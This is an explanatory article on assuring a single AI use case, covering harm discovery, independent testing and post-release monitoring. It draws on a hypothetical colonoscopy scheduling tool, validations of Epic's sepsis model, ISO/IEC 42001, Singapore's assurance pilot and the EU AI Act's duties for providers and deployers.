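# Assuring a specific AI use case: finding its harms, testing it independently and monitoring it after release

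## What it means to assure one use of AI

A hypothetical hospital wants to use an AI tool that reads the report of each patient's colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, and recommends a date for the next one. If the tool overlooks a growth mentioned in the report, it may recommend a date years too late. What evidence would justify using the tool?

AI assurance means gathering and judging such evidence. It aims to establish that an AI system has the properties someone claims for it, well enough that other people can rely on the claim. In the hospital, those people are the doctors who see the recommended date, the managers who are responsible for the tool, and the patients.

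A use case is one AI application doing one job, in one setting, for identified users and affected people. The application is the whole system in use: the model, its instructions, its data sources, any filters, the screen that shows the recommendation, and the steps people carry out before and after. A claim about a use case therefore covers much more than the model.

### Assurance and audit

The term "assurance" comes from accounting, which distinguishes it from "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. On its account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, while assurance also examines how people designed, built and introduced the system. Audits mostly come after deployment, whereas assurance runs from the first idea for the system through to its monitoring. An audit finds faults and breaches of rules, and assurance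 should help the team fix them. Audit is therefore a large part of assurance.

One of the two real systems on which Kim and colleagues tried their method shows why assurance should examine the process behind a system as well as the outcomes people feel. A private firm with more than 1,000 employees had built a tool to tag business documents. One of the project's leaders traced it to the firm's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the employees who were to use the tool, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it badly in testing and it never went into service, and the project would have failed even if the tags had been perfectly accurate.

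That case is based on four interviews about a project that had already ended. The researchers also collected no data on what either of their two systems produced. Their trial therefore shows that asking about process uncovers real problems, but it doesn't test their recommendation to examine process and outcomes together.

Other authors use "audit" for all of this. *Auditing large language models* (2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and reporting the result. The entity may be an AI system, an organisation, a process or some combination of these. The paper also recommends that audits continue after release and that auditor and developer work together, which covers most of what Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say they chose "assurance"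 partly because it suggests something proactive and potentially voluntary. Because "AI audit" can mean any of these things, someone who finds the phrase in a contract should ask what the auditor examined and when.

The different terms also reflect a real disagreement about how closely assessors should work with the organisations whose systems they assess. An assessor who helps to repair a system gains a stake in concluding that the repair worked. *Auditing large language models* accepts that people may reasonably doubt the independence of collaborative audits, but still holds that audits work best when the auditor and the audited organisation cooperate.

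### The organisation, the model and the use

Assurance can examine the company that develops a language model, the model itself, or the products built on it, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others. The 2023 paper's blueprint has a separate type of audit for each. Governance audits examine the company's procedures, incentives and lines of accountability. Model audits examine the model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a product. Application audits examine the products that others build on the model, and continue over time.

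The paper's governance audits are aimed at model developers, but an assessor can also ask a hospital whether it has a policy on AI and who may approve a new tool. This is framework-level assurance, the assessment of an organisation's policies, roles and processes for managing AI in general. An assessor of the invented hospital's framework might confirm that its rules require a test of every clinical tool before release, and an assessor of the model might confirm that it handles medical English well. Both could do this without reading any of the hospital's colonoscopy reports.

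Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, a 2025 exercise in which outside firms tested working AI applications, started from this gap. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the pilot. Its report gives context and complexity as the two reasons for testing the application as well as the model.

The same error matters more in some applications than in others. A fabricated detail is a nuisance in an employee helpdesk but a danger in a clinic. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, notes that a maker of aerospace parts may care much more about incorrect technical outputs than about hateful content, while the reverse is true for a virtual companion chatbot. The same answer can also be a failure in one application and correct in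 another, so a score for the model cannot determine whether that answer is acceptable in a given use. The agency tests its chatbots for giving medical advice, but would exempt one that teaches biology because it is supposed to respond to medical content.

Complexity means that an application connects the model to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection can fail. The best-measured example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compared models with and without this step. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval. With retrieval, the figure rose to 7.9%, even when the retrieved documents were safe. Of the unsafe responses with retrieval, 81.8% came from safe documents, so removing unsafe documents would not have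 prevented most of them.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) separates the possible causes by giving a model harmful requests under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contains the harmful answer, with related documents that lack it, and with random harmless documents. Tests on five open models gave strong evidence that a model's built-in safeguards do not guarantee safe behaviour once it retrieves documents. Whether harmless documents also made behaviour less safe depended on the model.

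Both studies give the hospital good reason to distrust predictions about the assembled tool's behaviour based on the model's test results. They don't estimate how often the hospital's tool will produce a wrong date, the error it fears, because they measure responses to harmful requests.

The model itself still needs testing. Some faults, such as those in the training data, cannot be addressed by anyone downstream, and Goh and colleagues warn that testing the application may shift the burden away from the model's developer. They intend their tests to supplement the developer's.

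### Discovery, testing and monitoring

Assuring a use case has three stages. In discovery, the hospital describes the use and identifies who could be harmed and how. In testing, someone measures how the application behaves. In monitoring, someone watches the released application for failures, changes and harms.

Each stage produces something the next one needs. Discovery produces a written description of the job, the users and the setting, with a list of possible harms. The hospital uses that list to set pass marks, the results the application must reach for each risk, before anyone runs a test. Testing produces results to compare with the pass marks, and a collection of failures. The person who decides on release needs both. So do the people who monitor the tool afterwards, who use the test results as a baseline for recognising a decline and the failures to decide where to look. The hospital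 returns to discovery if monitoring reveals a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen, and to testing when there is a new version of the model.

In *AI Assurance*, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They define assurance as discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, and divide the work before release into four steps: discovering what needs assurance, ranking the risks, evaluating them and managing them. A document called the assurance plan records the system's intended use, requirements specific enough to test, the risks, the monitoring arrangements, and the kinds of change that require the organisation to repeat the process.

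The sequence is a loop partly because conditions change after release. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) calls tests before release a snapshot, because the underlying model may drift and different people may start to use the application. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) In the hospital, a new template for colonoscopy reports might be enough to make the old test results a poor guide to how the application performs.

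But the loop also starts before release, because fixing one hazard can create others. Robbins and colleagues tried their process on a prototype robot that finds hospital patients and measures their vital signs without touching them. In the first round, the team singled out two hazards: measuring the wrong patient and getting lost. They redesigned the software so that a mix-up would require several unlikely, independent failures, and added a positioning system to check the robot's location. The new parts could fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process. They listed 58 risks in the completed system and tested it offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants before judging the risks adequately controlled. They only sketched the arrangements for monitoring, so the case illustrates the loop up to release but not after it.

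An organisation that cannot afford the whole assurance loop still benefits from doing part of it. Robbins and colleagues found that the discovery report was useful on its own, and Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable at the very beginning. They give the example of the document-tagging tool, which cost far more to build than a few conversations with its intended users would have.

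### Who takes part, and who judges

The developer builds the application or the model inside it, and often one company builds the model and another builds the application. The deployer, which is the hospital in the example, puts the application to use. Testers measure how it behaves. Users, such as the clinic's doctors, work with its outputs. Affected people live with the consequences, often without knowing the application exists.

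In real projects, one person can hold several of these roles. Kim and colleagues distinguish six (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities), but in their second case, a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, three of the seven people they interviewed were designer, developer and deployer at once. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities in either case. One of the housing system's users doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. Discovering harms depends on hearing from affected people, which is harder than listing them.

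Assessors differ in how independent they are of the system they judge. In first-party assessment, an organisation assesses its own system. In second-party assessment, a customer or partner assesses it, as when the hospital tests a vendor's tool before buying it. In third-party assessment, an independent body assesses it. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A hospital's internal audit department might meet that definition, but it is still part of the hospital, so its work counts as first-party assessment.

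External auditors are more credible than internal ones but have less access. *Auditing large language models* notes that internal auditors see more but run a greater risk of colluding with the people they audit, and that managers can ignore their findings when no outsider is watching. External auditors may never see the documents that matter. Kim and colleagues favour third parties. But one of the six experts they consulted, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation the lawyer had worked with submitting to one, because internal teams often know the business and the system better.

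### Singapore's pilot, sandbox and Starter Kit

Some organisations do let outside specialists test their AI. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit according to MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025). By May they had paired 17 organisations deploying AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

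The AI Verify Foundation says the exercise was meant to find out how practitioners test generative AI applications and to turn the findings into norms. The organisers also hoped to help create the conditions for an assurance market. Every application had to contain a language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or being prepared for release. The exercise covered technical testing, not compliance with processes. The entries included a tool for screening job candidates, an airport's chatbot, and a system at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports. The hospital's system is real and separate from the invented tool it resembles. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report is good evidence of how firms test and what they find difficult, but it does not show how often applications pass.

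The Global AI Assurance Sandbox succeeded the pilot on 7 July 2025 and has no end date. It introduces deployers to testers, who have up to three months to complete the tests and write a case study for publication. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), it offers neither a software environment for testing nor regulatory approval. The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by mid-2026. This total appears to include the pilot's 17.

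IMDA drew on the pilot for the Starter Kit. Version 1.0 appeared in January 2026, after a public consultation in which more than 60 companies commented. The kit contains voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models, mainly before release. It covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts that attackers write to override an application's safeguards. The consultation draft covered all of these except bias. In October 2026 IMDA added a companion kit for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the companion kit checks how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right.

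The IMDA kit sets out three steps for the tester: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test for those risks, and assess the results. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. It says no single baseline could serve every application, because a medical diagnosis application and a general enquiry service need different levels of accuracy.

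## What organisation-wide and vendor assurance show about a single use

The hospital that wants to use the colonoscopy tool will probably have some evidence already. Suppose the hospital and the tool's vendor each hold a certificate for the way they manage AI. The vendor has also sent a test report in which the tool recommended the right date for 96% of 2,000 colonoscopy reports from three other hospitals. The manager who has to approve the tool needs to know how much of the checking this evidence already covers.

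### What an AI management certificate covers

The certificate would normally be for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

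India has adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) shows what an assessor would look for at the hospital. The hospital decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The hospital then writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assesses its AI risks against them. It also assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with a reference list of 38. It may leave out any control on the list if it records the reason in its statement of applicability. Once the management system is running, the hospital has to monitor it, audit it internally at planned intervals and report the results to its top managers.

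Some of these controls do apply to a single use. The hospital must define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and must confirm that the system meets its requirements before deploying it. The guidance on these controls mentions acceptable error rates, test data that represent the intended use, and comparison with how people did the job without AI. An auditor could therefore ask for the file on the colonoscopy tool and expect it to include a test.

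However, the standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate. One hospital might accept a wrong date in one report in ten, and another in one in a thousand. Both could satisfy the control on validation if they had documented their criteria and kept to them. The auditor checks that the hospital tested the tool as it had planned to.

*What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, describes two stages of a certification audit. Auditors first review the organisation's documented policies and procedures for gaps, then check whether the organisation follows them. They work from samples, so a certified hospital may be running tools whose files no auditor has opened. ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006, a new standard for certifiers, as a way to make these audits consistent and credible.

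A certificate means that auditors found that the management system conformed to the standard within a stated scope. The scope is the first thing to read, because the standard allows an organisation to certify only part of itself. A vendor's certificate might cover its billing software but not its clinical products.

### The NIST framework and the AI Verify checklist

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST issues no certificates for it. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map (understand the setting and its risks), measure and manage. Two vendors can truthfully claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of work, so the hospital would have to ask what each had done. Kim and colleagues class both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as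 guidance mainly for an organisation's internal use, and this is part of their case for outside assessment.

Singapore's AI Verify framework combines technical tests with a process checklist covering 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Under each principle, the checklist lists processes and the documents that would show the organisation had carried them out. The organisation can complete the checklist itself. Each completed checklist covers a particular AI system, so it is closer to a single use than an ISO certificate is. But a "yes" beside an item about testing shows only that a test took place, so a reader needs the test report to find out how the system performed.

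The same caution applies to the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish, in some places because the law requires it.

### Why good processes can produce a bad application

According to Kim and colleagues, the AI auditing researcher Jakob Mökander distinguishes process audits, which examine a technology provider's governance structures and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of AI systems. Checking the hospital's procedures, as in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, is a process audit, while checking its dates by testing the colonoscopy tool on the hospital's reports is technology-oriented. Mökander complains that research on the two has flourished with little dialogue between them, and he argues that an effective audit has to link them.

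Kim and colleagues, whose method covers both, acknowledge that they do not try to show that a better process causes a better outcome. They rely on a widely accepted premise that it does, and say that a rigorous test would need long-term studies across several fields. The premise is plausible, because a team that has to write down an acceptable error rate before testing will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But the hospital still cannot use a certificate to estimate how many dates will be wrong.

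A careful organisation could still approve a tool that fails in part of its intended use. Suppose the hospital takes all its test reports from its main site, where doctors fill in a template, while doctors at a smaller clinic dictate theirs as free text. The committee believes that the sample represents the intended use, as the standard's guidance recommends, and everyone required to approve the tool does so. The tool then misreads the smaller clinic's reports. An auditor would still find the file complete, with a plan, a test, a result and an approval.

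Consultants and testing firms often make this argument, and they stand to gain from it. Resaro, which sells AI testing, notes in *What Can You Actually Assure in AI?* that a well-governed organisation can still deploy a system built on flawed or biased data. In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the consultancy Synoptix makes a stronger criticism, naming ISO 42001 and the NIST framework among approaches with serious limitations. It objects that standardised sets of controls assume a predefined list can cover every risk, whatever the model, data or use.

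ISO/IEC 42001's list of controls is not exhaustive. The standard requires an organisation to consider the setting in which it will use each system and to add controls where necessary. But the organisation makes all these judgements itself, and a reader cannot tell from the certificate how well it made them.

### Vendor evidence and the Epic sepsis model

The vendor's 96% figure at least concerns the tool's output, but it comes from other hospitals and depends on what the vendor counts as a right answer. The history of a tool for predicting sepsis shows how much this can matter.

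Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a statistical model that repeatedly scored each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

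In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* compares the tool's score of 63% in this test with the 76–83% that Epic had reported.

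These percentages are values of the "area under the curve", more often written as 0.76–0.83 and 0.63. The area measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that guessed would reach 0.5 and a perfect one would reach 1.

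A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. This choice affects staff, but the area under the curve does not depend on it. When a score of 6 or more triggered an alert, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33%.

The remaining 843 cases made up 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alert added little in most of those cases, because all but 183 of the patients received antibiotics in good time anyway.

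Singh traced the gap between the two scores to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use in different ways. It had also dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

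Epic's figure could be correct by Epic's own definition and still mislead a hospital that wanted warning of the cases its doctors were about to miss. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

The same question applies to the colonoscopy vendor's 96%. The vendor may have counted a date as right when it matched the one the patient's doctor had chosen. If so, a date would count as right even when the tool and the doctor had both overlooked the same growth. The figure would be much more reliable if specialists had reread all 2,000 reports and agreed on the correct dates. Even then, 80 dates would be wrong, and the hospital would need to know how many were a month too early and how many were five years too late.

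### What later validations of the sepsis model found

The Michigan result came from one health system, and later work showed that the model's performance varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, which ran silently on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given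 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were fairly close to the study's results.

A hospital could not have relied on another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

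The headline scores also leave out a weakness of the model in a patient's first hour. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded the model's scores from that hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during it. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The headline scores may also be somewhat too high because doctors were already seeing the alerts, which could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

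Local testing of one model at the same hospitals can also produce different results depending on how its predictions are judged. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They first judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and from the whole stay if not. The area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

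A vendor could honestly report the result of either analysis. The first is more relevant to a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert.

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The area dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms were muting later alerts that would have been useful. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it reduces interruptions, but warn that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. A hospital has to test the vendor's model with its own alert settings to find out which effect matters more on its wards.

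### What testing one application leaves out

Even good local evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Some may have had good reason, since the model reached 0.84 at one of the four systems. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them locally. Whether a hospital looks for evidence, and switches off a tool that fails, depends on how the hospital is run.

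Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, make the general argument that test results for a product need support from evidence about the organisation and its processes. They were reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

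The most obvious reason is that products change, and a test of one version does not guarantee anything about the next unless someone controls changes and repeats the relevant tests. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024, even though the underlying product had passed validation.

Commercial pressure is harder to test for. A score cannot show whether managers will keep paying for oversight once the tool seems to work, or whether anyone has the authority to stop it when that would be expensive. Barrett and colleagues argue that without defined powers of escalation and veto, nothing prevents commercial interests from overriding a safety judgement. They add that a safety case is only as reliable as the people who produce and maintain it, and that someone also needs to check the testing equipment.

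The argument concerns systems that could cause severe harm and draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it doesn't show that a hospital needs an aviation-style safety organisation to approve a scheduling aid. But the point about updates applies to almost any tool, and the point about vetoes applies wherever a wrong output can damage someone's health.

Tests of single applications also miss risks that spread across several of them. The colonoscopy tool, a discharge summariser and a referral assistant might each pass their own tests while depending on the same underlying model. A faulty update to that model would then affect three departments at once. Someone would notice the shared dependence only by comparing the records of all three applications. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the organisation a reason to keep such records, because its controls include documenting the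 components and data behind each system.

An auditor can confirm that the hospital has a committee with the power to withdraw a tool, but not that the committee will use that power next year. Minutes showing that the committee has delayed or withdrawn a tool, despite complaints from the department that wanted it, would be better evidence that it will than the written rule granting it the power.

### Reusing evidence without repeating the work

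The hospital can assess its shared governance arrangements, such as the incident process and the rules for approving changes, once and refer to that assessment for each new tool. For the colonoscopy tool, it then needs to check only that these arrangements have been applied to it. It checks whether the tool has a named owner, whether the incident form goes to someone who understands the tool, and whether the hospital has recorded which version it approved.

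Vendor evidence needs more care because a mismatch may not show in the headline figure. Before relying on the 96%, the hospital should establish which version the vendor tested, where the reports came from, what it counted as a correct date and what settings it used. A certified vendor should be able to answer quickly. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations decide what technical documentation each group of interested parties needs and provide it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists known limitations and validation records as items this documentation can include.

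Where the answers match the hospital's situation, the hospital can skip general tests of the model's medical English and focus on local differences, such as the smaller clinic's dictated reports. Even where the vendor's average is not useful, the hospital can use the vendor's errors to design its own test. If most of the 80 wrong dates came from reports that described several growths, for example, the test should include plenty of those reports. If the vendor refuses to explain how it decided which dates were right, the hospital can treat the 96% as a reason to keep considering the tool, but should not count it towards approval.

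The table sets out what the hospital can learn from each source and what it can carry over.

| Question | Framework evidence | Vendor or model evidence | Evidence from this use | What to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model handle medical reports in general? | Cannot tell | Yes, for the version tested | Partly, through errors traced to the model | The vendor's results, if the version matches |
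| Does the tool recommend the right dates for this hospital's patients? | Shows only whether the hospital requires a test | Gives an estimate from other hospitals | Yes, within the limits of the sample | The vendor's failures, as a guide to choosing test cases |
| Will doctors notice a wrong date? | Shows whether training and review steps exist | Only if the vendor's test included doctors at work | Yes, if the hospital's test includes its doctors | Existing training records and review procedures |
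| Will anyone notice if an update makes the tool worse? | Shows who must check, and whether they have done so before | Shows whether the vendor announces and tests its updates | Supplies the baseline for comparison | The hospital's change procedure and the vendor's update notices |
| Can someone stop the tool against commercial pressure? | Partly, through formal powers and past decisions | Cannot tell | Cannot tell before a dispute arises | The governance assessment, with recent decisions added |
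| Do several tools share one weakness? | Yes, if the hospital records what each tool depends on | Identifies the components of one product | Cannot tell from one tool alone | The hospital's central record, with this tool added |
| Do patients fare better with the tool? | Cannot tell | Only if the vendor has studied patient outcomes | Only by following patients after release | Outcome studies from similar hospitals, as a starting estimate |

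## Which laws require assurance of a particular use

Before it spends money on testing, the hospital should find out whether the law already requires someone to assess the tool. That depends on where the hospital is, what the tool is for and who supplied it. Companies that sell AI products usually have heavier duties than the organisations that use them, and a hospital that builds its own tool may have both sets of duties.

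### The EU AI Act's high-risk systems

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the wording of both.

One is a list of uses called Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, decides for itself whether the exception applies. If it decides that it does, it has to record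 its reasons before release and enter the system in an EU database.

An AI system is also high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that certain EU product-safety laws regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Neither set of high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one such standard so far, on quality management.

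If a vendor sold the first unit of a model before the relevant date, later units of the same model stay outside the high-risk rules until the vendor significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that those rules do not cover. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to public hospitals.

Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

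### What the provider owes

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

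These thresholds are effectively pass marks, but the Act doesn't give numbers for them. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides how many errors are too many, but under the Act a regulator can demand proof that the system complies. Article 9 covers only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the hospital had too few doctors to check the recommended dates, the hospital would be responsible for fixing that.

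Test data must represent the people and the setting for which the provider intends the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it and any known circumstances that could change it. Under these rules, the colonoscopy vendor would have to send, along with its figure of 96%, much of the information the hospital would otherwise have to ask for.

The provider then has to show that the system meets the requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For every Annex III area except biometrics, this procedure is internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, so a company that makes software for screening job applicants assesses its own product without an independent inspection. (New York City, by contrast, requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools.) Regulated products follow the procedure in their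 own product law, which often involves a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, post-market monitoring requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that, where relevant, this should include how the system interacts with other AI systems and software. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. If it publishes them on that date, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use them before their duties begin.

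### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, nearly all of which concern the period after release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

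Nothing on the list requires a deployer to test the system on its own cases. The closest duty is to ensure that the input data the deployer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That might prompt the hospital to ask whether the tool can handle the smaller clinic's dictated reports, but the hospital could meet the duty without checking any of the dates the tool recommends. A local test like the one that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan would be optional under the AI Act, as it was in the United States.

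Some deployers must also look for harms before they first use an Annex III system, by assessing its impact on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, and systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

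The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, and the specific harms they may suffer. It also covers human oversight, what the deployer will do if harm occurs, and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the regulator and updates them when the facts change. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer can reuse the relevant parts of a data-protection impact assessment.

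An ordinary private company that screens job applicants does not have to carry out such an assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, and that national authorities may impose stricter scrutiny. If so, a public deployer also has to check its own country's rules.

### Classifying the colonoscopy tool

Suppose the hospital is a public one in an EU country, and the vendor sells the tool under its own name to read colonoscopy reports and recommend follow-up dates. Annex III includes some healthcare uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public services and triaging emergency patients, but not recommending when a patient should return for an examination. Whether the tool is high-risk therefore depends on the product route, which in this case means the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017.

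The first deciding fact is whether the vendor intends the tool for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients, which would make it a medical device. The vendor's instructions and advertising both count as evidence of that intention. A tool that uses the findings to work out when a patient needs another examination very likely has a medical purpose. If it only copied the doctor's chosen date into the booking system, it would be administrative software, outside the device rules.

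The vendor couldn't avoid this by calling the tool a convenience. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software used solely for purposes such as efficiency and convenience, but that exclusion exempts neither software whose failure would endanger health nor a system that is itself a medical device.

The second fact is the tool's risk class under the device regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An overlooked growth can turn into cancer, so the vendor and its assessor might well disagree about the class. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act in any of the three classes, because they all require a notified body. The Act's duties for it begin on 2 August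 2028. European device regulators revised their 2019 guidance on classifying software in June 2025, so the hospital should check which version the vendor used.

The device regulation itself already applies, so the hospital can ask for the tool's certificate and check that the purpose and version on it match what the vendor is offering.

The third fact is who counts as the provider. If the hospital had built the tool from a general-purpose chatbot, it could become the provider and take on all the duties the vendor has now. The European Union's 2026 amendments would then require the chatbot's supplier to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a hospital should read the chatbot's terms of use before building its own tool. It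 should also take legal advice, because the device regulation relaxes its rules for some devices that hospitals make for their own use, which could change the tool's classification.

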